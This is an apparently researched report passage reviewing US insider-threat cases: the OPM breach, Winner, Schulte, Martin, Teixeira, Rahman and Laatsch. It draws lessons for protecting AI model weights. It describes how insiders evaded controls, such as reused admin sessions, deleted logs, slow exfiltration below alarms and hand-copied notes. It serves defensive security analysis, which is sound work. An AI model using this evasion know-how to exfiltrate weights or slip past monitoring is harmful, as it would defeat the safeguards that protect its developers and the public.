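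A source in the intelligence community suggested to Krebs that intruders who could steal records unnoticed for so long might also have altered them, perhaps granting clearances to people they had recruited in advance. Krebs had heard no good answer to this concern. There is no public evidence that the intruders altered records, but the logs were so poor that it would be hard to rule out.

A single SF-86 is sensitive but not ordinarily classified. The executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that merits classification. A near-complete list of the people a government trusts with secrets, including their weaknesses, looks like a candidate. OPM nevertheless held the files on ordinary unclassified systems, so someone could steal them without breaching a classified network.

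### Who took the files, and what anyone has done with them

The committee's staff judged that a group called Axiom had "likely" carried out the intrusion found in March 2014, and that another, Deep Panda, had likely carried out those found in April 2015. According to Federal News Network, the staff based this on malware and methods resembling those in other hacks publicly linked to the two groups. Dark Reading reported that security experts regard both as Chinese state groups, and that the two had used similar malware and infrastructure at OPM. That similarity suggests they were working together, but also makes it harder to tell which group did what.

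In June 2015 Clapper, still the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, and in 2020 Attorney General William Barr publicly attributed the theft to China. China has denied responsibility. The attribution is probably right, but it goes further than the technical evidence US officials have published, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

There is much less evidence of what the thieves did with the data. In July 2015 OPM said it had no information suggesting any misuse. The strongest sign of harm to intelligence work is a Washington Post report, cited by Krebs, that the CIA pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing after the breach. This shows that the CIA thought China could identify the officers, but not that China had done so. No public case shows a foreign intelligence service using an OPM file to recruit or extort someone, though neither side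 would have much reason to publicise one.

Some of the people in the files say criminals used their identities to open credit accounts and file false tax returns. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let their case against OPM and KeyPoint go ahead (*In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*). At that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the fraud came from the breach.

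Opinions of the damage vary. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel to the NSA, called the data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", as Inverse reported, but also said the theft was not the end of American human intelligence. House staff thought the country would never truly know the damage, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. Robert Knake, in *Placing the Office of Personnel Management Hack in Perspective*, was "a bit blasé" about the theft. He thought that China, if it was responsible, had done worse online, and that the theft drew attention because it involved personal data.

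### The repair, from 2015 to 2026

OPM told the committee in June 2016 that it had finished introducing two-factor log-in for all users. It had also installed software that stops sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, from leaving the network without authorisation.

Auditors were less satisfied. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* found up to 23 major systems running without a valid authorisation, about twice as many as before the breach became public. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that OPM was still behind on encryption, two-factor log-in and limiting access to staff who needed it (Nextgov, *After Huge Hack, OPM Still Hasn't Learned Its Lesson*, 2017). By November 2025 the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) judged that strong multi-factor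 log-in was in place. But OPM still had no complete inventory of its software, partly because it had cancelled the project meant to produce one, and it had not set secure configurations for every system.

By then OPM no longer ran the investigations. A new bureau took them over in 2016, with the Defense Department building its computer systems. In 2019 the work moved to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which already oversaw companies with classified contracts.

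The government was also changing how it vets people, under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its central idea is continuous vetting, in which DCSA runs automatic record checks instead of periodic reinvestigations. A new arrest or bad debt raises an alert, and an analyst checks whether the alert is genuine and serious. Investigators may then gather facts for an adjudicator, who can withdraw the clearance.

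Continuous vetting might have helped with Snowden, since the NSA missed an entry in his CIA file. But he and Manning could both copy files without first running up a debt or committing a recorded crime. Continuous vetting also requires keeping personnel files online and connected to other databases, which makes them harder to protect than files in a locked archive.

It's difficult to tell from outside how well the alerts work. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that, after complaints from contractors, DCSA was gathering more information in September 2026 on how it manages and resolves them.

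The new computer system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is meant to handle everything from the application to continuous vetting. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (February 2026) says DCSA now expects to finish in 2027 or the 2028 fiscal year, after pausing development in 2024 to write a recovery plan. Elodie Collins's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* (2026) reports that the department had spent $2.4 billion by the end of the 2024 fiscal year and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Some of the $2.4 billion went to keeping the old systems running. DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, told Congress that the agency had been "in the midst of an identity crisis", according to IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo*.

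At the February hearing, GAO said that DCSA had its first reliable cost estimate, but that its schedule was still unreliable and lacked an analysis of what might cause delays. A Top Secret clearance was taking more than 200 days, 80 per cent longer than the government's goal. In June a DCSA official said that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That presumably applies to particular steps, with a person reviewing the results. In July GAO was still pressing the director of national intelligence to act on its priority recommendations on vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

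### A file on the people who can reach the weights

If a few thousand AI engineers joined the more than four million people who hold US clearances, their files would be the most useful ones to a foreign intelligence service that wanted model weights. The service can already find many AI researchers through their papers and online profiles, but the clearance files would show who is in debt or has been treated for depression. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so many of the new forms would also list parents and siblings abroad. Those relatives would have no say in being listed, like the 1.8 million non-applicants in OPM's files.

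A company could vet its own staff instead, keeping their records out of the government's database. But if it looked as deeply into their finances, families and health as the government does, it would hold the same kind of file, probably on a network with fewer outside auditors than OPM had. It might also hire a private investigator, and the OPM intruders got in with a private investigator's log-in.

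A company could keep fewer records under either kind of vetting. It could record only whether someone passed, delete the interview notes and bank records, and store what remained apart from its ordinary personnel system. Continuous vetting limits how much it can delete, because the checks need up-to-date identity details for everyone enrolled, and an investigator following up an alert will want to know what the person disclosed before. The most sensitive record may be the list of people authorised to approve a copy of the weights. Two-person control would make that list more valuable, since a thief trying to get round the rule would need to know which two people to approach.

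## 2016 to 2017: Stolen hacking tools and one printed report

In 2016 and 2017 the government found three more cleared insiders who had taken classified material using their own log-ins, unlike the intruders at OPM, who needed other people's. Reality Winner mailed a single printed report to a news outlet, Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's archive of hacking tools, and Harold Martin filled his house and car with files from two decades of government work.

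Their cases show the difference between preventive and detective controls. A preventive control blocks an act, such as by disabling a computer's USB ports or refusing to copy a file until a second person approves. A detective control, such as a print log or user activity monitoring, records the act or raises an alarm. Detection can deter people who know about it, and a prompt response to an alarm can stop a theft. Once the material has left, a record of who took it helps the police but doesn't make it secret again.

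### Six people had printed it

Winner left the Air Force in December 2016 and started work as a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia in February 2017, with a TS/SCI clearance. On 9 May, according to the facts she accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018), she searched for a four-day-old intelligence report, printed it and took it out of the building. The report described Russian intelligence activities against targets in the United States, and she mailed it to The Intercept.

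*Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), written by an FBI agent, describes how the government found Winner. On 30 May the outlet contacted the NSA about a forthcoming story and gave it a copy of the document. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The NSA checked who had opened the report and found that six people had printed it. It then examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed e-mail contact with the outlet. The FBI questioned her at home on 3 June. She confessed, and agents arrested her.

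The NSA could reconstruct Winner's searches as well as her printing. emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* quoted a search-warrant affidavit in which investigators said that her searches on the classified system had led her to the report and that she had printed no other intelligence report that month. The printed page may also have identified her. Rob Graham, a security researcher quoted in the Sun Journal, found tiny yellow dots in The Intercept's scans that encode a printer's serial number and the time of printing. Garrick did not mention the dots, and the NSA hardly needed them once it had a list of six names.

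None of these records prevented Winner from taking the report out of the building. She had no need to know what was in it, since it had nothing to do with her job, but she could find it with a search and print it without asking anyone, and nobody stopped her when she left with it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement from U.S. Attorney Bobby L. Christine Regarding Sentencing for Reality Winner* lists several warning signs. About eight days before she started the job, Winner installed software to hide her internet activity. Two days before, she saved a web page listing the addresses where eight media outlets accept leaks. On her first day, she sent messages mocking her security training. Much of this probably happened on her own devices, where her employer could not see it. Christine also said that Winner had researched whether anyone would detect a thumb drive in a Top Secret computer,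 and had then inserted one. The government never recovered the drive, so it is hard to know whether she used it to take anything out.

In August 2018 a judge sentenced Winner to 63 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. Christine called it the longest sentence anyone had received for a leak to the media. Sentencing guidelines recommended 87 to 108 months, and government experts had judged that this one report caused exceptionally grave damage. Prosecutors still preferred a plea agreement, because a trial would have forced the government to declassify Top Secret material or risk disclosing it.

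The logs were useful largely because The Intercept had shown the NSA a copy of the report. If Winner had given it to a foreign intelligence service, nobody would have had a reason to check who had printed it. It also helped that the log listed only six people. An AI company whose engineers copy weights between servers every day would have a much longer list.

### A warning, then the theft

The CIA also learned of its loss from a publisher, but much later. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. They revealed how the CIA had hacked Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices, according to Fortune (2024).

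Schulte was a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence from 2012 to 2016, and for a time he also administered one of the servers on which its developers built tools. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved him to a different branch in March 2016 after disputes with another developer. In April he used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he had been taken off because of the move. The CIA detected this, warned him, and ordered that administrator rights be transferred from the developers to another division.

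But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his rights, and the session still worked. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the tool archive. He then put the network back to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from home and wiped his computer's drives on 5 May.

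The CIA had caught Schulte misusing his access and tried to revoke it before he stole anything, but failed because it left his open session running. An AI company could make the same mistake by closing an engineer's account while leaving a running job or a stored access key that still reaches the weights.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which is public only in part, called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force could not be more precise because nobody had been monitoring users on the development network.

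The true amount may be nearer the lower figure. Schneier (2020), in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, quoted a commentator who treated the range as an estimate from early in the investigation. The commentator said the trial showed that Schulte had tried to make sure one terabyte of data transferred properly. Even one terabyte could hold the weights of some large AI models.

The task force found ordinary faults. Users shared administrator-level passwords. The CIA had not put most of its sensitive cyber weapons into compartments, and it had no effective controls on removable media. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The unit had also failed to plan how to limit the damage if its tools became public. The task force blamed a culture that had too often "prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security".

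None of this broke the CIA's rules. The agency had certified and accredited the network, and the task force accepted that it met all the agency's requirements at the time. Government-wide standards had called for monitoring on classified networks in 2012, but more than three years later the CIA still didn't require it on mission systems, the networks run by its operational units. It had concentrated on its main office network. Its frequent security reviews of privileged users also left out people with special access on mission systems, including tool developers. The NSA had at least planned the controls it failed to finish after Snowden.

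The theft went unnoticed for ten and a half months. If Schulte had taken the files for a foreign state and nobody had published them, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought monitoring users and auditing the servers properly "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft". It was probably right to be least sure about prevention. Schulte deleted logs, so stopping him would have required records that an administrator couldn't reach and an alert that brought someone to his desk that same evening.

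The most valuable part of the archive was a folder called Gold, which held the final versions of all the CIA's tools and their source code. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, which was better protected than the rest of the archive and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older tools when newer and more easily exploited versions were in Gold. Prosecutors later said that Schulte had stolen copies of the "entire" development archives, which is hard to reconcile with the task force's view.

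The Gold folder is rare direct evidence that size can protect a digital file, but the evidence is weak because the folder was also better guarded and nobody can separate the two effects. An AI company can still use both protections by keeping the weights in a more restricted place than the rest of its code and limiting how fast data can leave that place.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. The U.S. Department of Justice put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a former senior CIA official called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor" at trial. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) described the leaks as largely inconsequential because most were manuals for old tools. Both accounts could be fair. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had released mainly guides and a limited amount of source code, but the CIA had to plan for the possibility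 that others had everything Schulte took.

Prosecutors said that Schulte wanted revenge for the CIA's response to his security breaches. In March 2020, a jury found him guilty of contempt of court and false statements but could not agree on the espionage and hacking charges over the theft, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A second jury convicted him of those charges in July 2022. Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023) reported that the judge later threw out an obstruction charge and upheld the rest. A third jury convicted him of offences involving child sexual abuse images.

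In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years, most of it for the CIA leak. The Reporters Committee called it the longest sentence so far for unauthorised disclosure outside traditional spying. Schulte appealed, and in July 2025 Furman refused to suspend an order forfeiting his property during the appeal, according to Inner City Press.

### Twenty years of files in a house in Maryland

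Martin took far more than Winner over a much longer period, and apparently gave it to nobody. The FBI searched his home in Glen Burnie, Maryland, on 27 August 2016, four months after Schulte's theft and six months before the CIA learned of that theft. Since 1993 he had worked for at least seven contractors at military and intelligence agencies, with clearances up to TS/SCI.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) reports that agents seized six boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices holding, "conservatively, fifty terabytes" of information. Many documents with classification markings lay in the open in his home office or in his car, which he parked in the driveway.

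The 50-terabyte figure covers everything on Martin's devices, because investigators had not yet worked out which files were classified or which came from the government. If he had taken all of it from his workplaces at a steady rate over twenty years, he would have taken about 7 gigabytes a day, which fits easily on a thumb drive. An alarm set for sudden bulk copying might not have gone off. A limit on how much data leaves a system therefore has to count each person's total over months as well as over a day.

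A fragment of a model's weights would not be useful to a thief in the way a single classified document can be, so someone stealing weights slowly would have to continue until they had nearly all of them. Martin stole classified material for almost two decades. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (2019), he admitted that he had begun in the late 1990s. His plea agreement listed 20 documents as examples, from the NSA, the CIA, US Cyber Command and the agency that runs spy satellites. One was dated 17 August 2016, ten days before the search, so he was still taking documents more than three years after Snowden's leaks, while the NSA was telling Congress about its repairs.

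Prosecutors wrote that Martin had defeated "myriad, expensive controls". They did not explain how, but some of the failures are clear from what they found. He kept his access to classified work through a succession of employers, so vetting did not expose him. One document he took was a plan for operations against an enemy of the United States. Its heading restricted it to people with an absolute need to know, and Martin had no part in the operation. He took both paper and digital files, so checks on printing, removable media and bags all failed, if his workplaces had them. He had also signed numerous agreements and taken training that warned him about insider threats.

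Martin had studied computer security and was working on a doctorate in it. In a letter to his co-workers, apparently from 2007, he wrote, "You are missing most of the basics in security practice", and the classified material later found in his house tends to support that criticism.

In July 2019 Judge Richard Bennett sentenced Martin to nine years in prison, as set out in the plea agreement. Bennett acknowledged that there was no evidence that Martin had meant to pass the material on, but said that people's lives had potentially been in danger, DW reported. In 2016 prosecutors had suspected that Martin did mean to pass it on, pointing out that some of the handwritten notes in his car explained basic concepts, as if for readers outside the intelligence agencies.

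The theft did harm even if nobody else saw the files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* noted that the government often has to treat such material as compromised, and then change or abandon the programmes concerned. The NSA was earlier forced to abandon important initiatives because Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in its hacking unit, took Top Secret material home from 2010 to 2015, according to the department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. He was sentenced to 66 months in prison.

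In August 2016, the month of Martin's arrest, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The timing made Martin an obvious suspect, but the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that October that nothing in the court filings explicitly connected him to the group. SecurityWeek's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Be Sentenced in Stolen Documents Case* still described his case as mysterious in 2019. The 20 documents in his plea agreement include a user's guide to an NSA tool, but not the tool itself. It has not been publicly established who took the Shadow Brokers' files, and it may have been an outsider, so they are poor evidence about insiders.

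### Stolen files that someone can run

Unlike Manning's cables and Winner's report, which mattered because people could read them, a hacking tool matters mainly because someone can run it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using an exploit that the Shadow Brokers had published, and it disrupted British hospitals. The people behind it didn't need to understand how the NSA had found the flaw. Similarly, someone who steals model weights could run the model without understanding how its developer had trained it.

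Schulte's case is the closest match to the theft of model weights. He took working code as well as documents, in a quantity comparable to a large model, and he had legitimate access because he helped build the tools. Martin's case is a looser precedent because the public record shows that he had documents about tools rather than the tools themselves, and nobody knows how much of his 50 terabytes was classified. But his case does show that a technical worker can remove digital files for many years without anyone stopping him.

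Stolen weights differ from stolen hacking tools in what the owner can do after discovering the theft. A hacking tool usually depends on a flaw in someone else's product, so an agency that learns of a theft quickly can warn the manufacturer, which can fix the flaw and make the tool much less useful. Stolen weights have no such remedy, so detecting the theft would only let an AI company identify the thief and prepare for misuse. Controls that only detect theft are therefore less useful for weights than they were for the CIA's tools, unless they work quickly enough to interrupt the copying.

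Schulte's route through the backups also matters for AI companies. A company saves many copies of a model during training and may keep old ones for years. A late copy could be almost as good as the finished model. Each copy needs the same protection as the one that serves customers.

The CIA's tools were already classified and on an accredited network, but the task force did not think this was enough. It recommended extra restrictions for offensive cyber tools under the executive order on classification, including physical and technical barriers between groups of people and strict need-to-know access. It judged the threat to the tools and their vulnerability to be "exceptional", which is also the order's test for creating a special access program. Stricter separation would have slowed the developers, who could no longer have browsed and reused one another's code so freely. It would similarly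 slow AI researchers who experiment on the same weights.

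## 2023 to 2026: Teixeira and the leaks that followed the reforms

Jack Teixeira's case is a better test of the insider-threat rules that followed Manning's leak than Snowden's, because agencies were still introducing those rules when Snowden copied the NSA's files. When Teixeira began taking classified material from an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, around January 2022, Executive Order 13587 had been in force for ten years and the minimum standards for nine. His colleagues noticed four times that he was taking an interest in intelligence he had no need to see. He kept leaking until shortly before the FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023.

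The fullest official account of how Teixeira's unit handled him is the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). It is dated August, and the Air Force released it on 11 December, according to Defense One's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations*. The investigators worked separately from the FBI and finished before he pleaded guilty in March 2024, so they treated the leaks as allegations.

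### A maintenance account on JWICS

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and received his TS/SCI clearance in the summer of 2021. He worked for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. According to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, his main task was to maintain and repair the classified workstations that other members of the wing used. This work required access to JWICS, a Top Secret network. That access also let him read the intelligence on the network, and he ran hundreds of searches for documents unrelated to his duties.

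Teixeira posted what he found to Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. For about a year he typed out paragraphs of text. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of the documents, eventually hundreds of them, some about the war in Ukraine and troop movements there. Olsen said in *Assistant Attorney General Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks on Guilty Plea* that this allowed hundreds of people in Teixeira's chat groups to pass the material on, and that Teixeira clearly knew some of them were abroad.

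According to the inspector general, Teixeira had reportedly said he was worried that someone would catch him copying out text in the secure work area, so he began taking documents home and photographing them there. A colleague had already confronted him over a handwritten note. But nobody was checking what he printed, and the new method let him leak far more. At the plea hearing, a prosecutor said he had printed hundreds of classified documents, WOKV reported.

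### Four sightings and one diluted report

The inspector general listed the four occasions on which members of the unit noticed what Teixeira was doing.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did | What it told security officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on TS/SCI websites | Told his supervisor, who put nothing in writing | Nothing |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop such research; wrote a memo for the file | Nothing |
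| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and used what seemed to be TS/SCI information to answer some | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote another memo | Nothing |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo and told more senior members of the squadron | A much milder version, without the memos |

Nobody checked what was on Teixeira's sticky note or whether he shredded it. At the October briefing he claimed the information was also available from open sources. The unit did not believe him, but it still did not report the matter to anyone outside.

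The investigators concluded that three people in the unit knew they had a duty to report and deliberately did not. Members who held back the details feared that security officials might "overreact". If any of the three had come forward, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and alerted the authorities, which the inspector general thought might have shortened the leak by several months. The first three sightings came before he began posting photographs, probably the worst part of the leak, so a prompt report of any of them could have stopped him before he posted any. It would have come too late for the text he had been posting since early 2022.

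The three people had much less reason for alarm than hindsight suggests. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*, investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was disclosing anything. They seem to have thought they had a nosy airman who kept ignoring instructions, a discipline problem that doesn't look much like spying. An AI company's managers would face the same awkward choice with a talented engineer who kept opening directories outside their project.

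The Air Force's central insider-threat hub was supposed to combine computer monitoring with personnel, security and law-enforcement records, as the 2012 standards required. Concerns would normally reach the hub through the wing's information protection office and then the one at the higher command. Nobody in the unit properly started that process, so the staff trained to spot such patterns never reviewed the four incidents. In the inspector general's account, colleagues made all four sightings, and none came from an automatic alert.

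### Why an account looked like permission

The inspector general's central finding was that some personnel misunderstood need-to-know. They believed that anyone with a TS/SCI clearance and an account was allowed to examine whatever they could find on JWICS. IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it, but not to the intelligence it carries.

Teixeira's unit invited its IT specialists to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered, an effort it called "know your why". The briefings contained more highly classified information than that purpose required. They also made it harder for colleagues to question what Teixeira was reading, because his superiors wanted him to take an interest.

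Part of the problem predated the unit. A 1995 executive order defines need-to-know as a decision that the holder of information makes about a person who wants it. This works for a paper file in a safe, but on a searchable network readers decide for themselves what to open, as Manning did with the Reykjavik cable. The inspector general called the 1995 approach insufficient for digital information. Under some newer TS/SCI standards, readers must acquire only the information their work requires, but this still relies on their honesty.

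This finding applies to model weights better than most of the record does. Data centre staff who replace failed drives and restart servers need the machines to work, but have no reason to read or copy the weights on them. A company could clear them all to Top Secret and still leave the weights as open to them as JWICS was to Teixeira. To enforce need-to-know, it would have to build the limit into the system, so that a maintenance account could restart a server but not export a file.

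### Nights, printers and paperwork

The inspector general also named several indirect causes, including inconsistent reporting rules. Defense Department and Air Force rules clearly required people to report a possible compromise of SCI to the proper security official. For security incidents in general, some instructions allowed them to tell a supervisor instead, depending on the level of classification. Some members of the wing mistakenly thought telling a supervisor was enough in this case too.

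Discipline was also slow. Teixeira was serving on federal orders, so his local commanders had to coordinate any punishment with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Some witnesses thought supervisors avoided this coordination by giving verbal warnings or writing informal memos, which could pile up without anyone senior reading them together.

Supervision was weakest at night. When there was no intelligence mission, Teixeira's three-person crew had the TS/SCI facility to itself, and its main duties were to keep the heating and air conditioning running and answer the phones. Crew members sometimes worked alone for hours. No system controlled or monitored print jobs, and the unit had no rules for printed material, so anyone on the shift could have printed large amounts undetected.

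Teixeira's clearance investigation had turned up some negative information, though the inspector general's summary gave no details. The adjudicators weighed it against everything else they knew about him, as the guidelines require, and granted the clearance. The inspector general did not say they were wrong, but found signs that Teixeira could have been a candidate for closer monitoring. The adjudicators told the wing only that he had passed, so his unit judged each incident without knowing about the earlier concerns. It might have acted faster if it had known.

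Inspections should have exposed some of this. The wing's information security programme "lacked meaningful activity prior to 2023", and its own inspection data had shown problems since 2020. A separate team gathered feedback from 199 members, four-fifths of whom thought the security training was ineffective. Members also described people following one another through secure doors and leaving classified terminals unlocked. The team rated the programme that oversees intelligence activities as compliant, even though many members of the intelligence group hadn't completed its training. As at the NSA, where auditors had found officials recording unfinished controls as complete, a passing grade was poor evidence that a control worked.

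### Fifteen people and fifteen years

From 7 September 2023, Air National Guard leaders took action against 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. The wing commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command, as did two other commanders whom the Air Force had already suspended. The Air Force also reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units. Controls on classified information can be enforced quite severely after a failure, but most of these people had contributed to the leak only by tolerating the conditions that allowed it.

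Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts under a deal that called for 132 to 200 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Air National Guardsman Pleads Guilty*. In November 2024 Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years. She told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison* reported. A court-martial in March 2025 added a dishonourable discharge but no more prison time.

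Prosecutors thought Teixeira had leaked to impress friends on the internet. At his court-martial, he said his punishment was worth it if he had saved one life in the war, CBS News reported. The prosecutors' explanation fits his audience better, since he posted to a group of gamers and not to a newspaper. An AI engineer with the same motive might show off a stolen model to friends without wanting to help a foreign state or warn the public, and one of those friends could then copy it.

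### What the Pentagon reviewed and what it changed

In a memorandum four days after the arrest, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered every part of the department to check immediately that it was following existing rules on access controls, auditing and user activity monitoring for classified networks. He also ordered a 45-day review of security policy.

The review covered personnel, information, buildings and training. A senior official said "there wasn't a single point of failure" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon review finds no ‘single point of failure’ in Discord leaks*). The official blamed ambiguous policies, which people applied less consistently the further they were from headquarters. Bertuca (2023), in *DOD working new information security policies following leak*, reported that officials saw no systemic problem but did see steady growth in the number of classified facilities and of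 people with access to them. The department published a fact sheet and Austin's memo but not the review itself, according to Federal News Network.

The review relied partly on a 50-question survey in which each part of the department assessed itself, so its reassuring tone deserves some scepticism. A report that July from the department's inspector general, whose auditors had examined the NSA's security reforms after Snowden, was less reassuring. *Review of DoD OIG-Issued Reports Related to Protecting Classified Information* (2023) counted 690 security recommendations since 2013, of which 185 were still open in May 2023. Some of those may have been minor or recent, but more than a quarter is a lot to leave open after a decade of insider-threat reform.

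Austin's memo of 30 June 2023 contained 14 directives, according to DefenseScoop's *Sec. Austin issues new guidance to streamline Pentagon’s protection of classified information*. The main ones were these:

- Assign everyone in the department to a security office, and account for them in its security databases.
- Check that people with SCI access still need it. This applied only to parts of the department outside the intelligence community.
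- Enforce need-to-know on electronic files, in phases, by checking a user's credentials against what each document requires.
- Appoint Top Secret control officers to improve the tracking of Top Secret material.
- Install equipment to detect phones and other electronic devices in SCIFs.
- Set up a joint office within 90 days to oversee user activity monitoring across all the department's networks.

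The third directive addressed the failure at Otis most directly, but it was also the hardest to carry out, because someone has to decide who may open each document in a very large collection. The phone detectors would have done little about Teixeira's photographs, which he reportedly took at home. Officials also worried about overcorrecting. One told reporters the aim was to validate need-to-know, "not necessarily turning off access", much the same balance senators had wanted after Manning.

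The Defense Department made some of the changes permanent on 20 December 2024, twenty months after Teixeira's arrest, when it replaced a 2014 directive with an instruction, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024). The instruction requires each part of the department to run an insider-threat hub and monitor users on its classified systems, including systems that contractors run. It also creates a department-wide hotline, which should help people who don't know where to report a concern, and orders the head of the National Guard Bureau to develop procedures for applying the policy to Guard units, such as the one Teixeira served in.

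The instruction does not mention the joint monitoring office. Instead, the undersecretary for intelligence and security and the chief information officer share oversight of monitoring. The department may have decided that coordination would be enough, or it may have set up the office under some other authority. The instruction also incorporated an August 2023 memorandum that stood down a monitoring programme on the department's unclassified network, two months after Austin had called for better monitoring on all networks. Monitoring of unclassified systems now depends on each component's priorities and its assessment of the risk. This matters for AI because most model weights are currently stored on unclassified systems.

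### Rahman: posted within days, charged within weeks

Asif Rahman, who had worked for the CIA since 2016 and held a TS/SCI clearance, leaked two highly classified documents in October 2024 while working overseas. The documents, which then appeared on social media, concerned Israeli plans to attack Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to prison for illegally sharing ‘top secret’ information* (2025). Prosecutors charged him the following month, and agents arrested him in Cambodia. The Hacker News' *Top Secret National Defense Documents* (2025) reported that he also tried to cover up what he had done.

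Rahman pleaded guilty in January 2025, three months after the leak, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. In June a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

The government found Rahman much faster than it had found Teixeira or Schulte, but only after the documents were public. Publication gave investigators a reason to look, as it had with Winner. We can learn little about Austin's directives from Rahman's case, because they did not bind the CIA. The 2012 standards did bind it, but they did not stop a cleared analyst from taking two documents, too few for controls on bulk copying to detect.

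### Laatsch: a man who worked on the monitoring

Nathan Laatsch is a harder case for anyone who expects monitoring to stop insiders. He joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 2019 as an IT specialist and worked with its Insider Threat Division. According to *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025), his job was to enable monitoring of the agency's computer users, including employees under secret investigation.

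In March 2025 Laatsch offered classified information to a friendly foreign government. ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identified the government as Germany and said he had become disillusioned with the US administration. The FBI learned of the offer from a tip, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, and an agent began writing to him, posing as someone from that government.

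Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026) reports that in late April, Laatsch copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk and took the notes out over about three days. He then typed them up and left them on a thumb drive in a northern Virginia park. In an accompanying message, he said he had included "a decent sample size" to show the range of products he could see. He asked for citizenship and said he did not need money. Between 15 and 27 May he copied more pages and carried them out in his clothing. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reported that he used his socks and lunchbox to carry them.

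Agents arrested Laatsch on 29 May 2025, and his guilty plea became public on 27 August 2026. He faces up to life in prison and is due to be sentenced on 27 January 2027 (Gokmen 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*).

Laatsch's is the one recent case in which the authorities caught the leaker in time. He repeatedly carried secrets out of the building, but he gave them to the FBI, so as far as the public record shows no foreign government received them. The authorities caught him because of a tip, which a hostile service would probably not have passed on. His access also looks similar to that in earlier cases. Almost two years after the Pentagon promised to enforce need-to-know on electronic files, an IT specialist could still read enough intelligence to offer a varied sample. Some of that access may have been legitimate, since he worked in a sensitive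 office. The directive to recheck SCI access also did not cover intelligence agencies such as the DIA.

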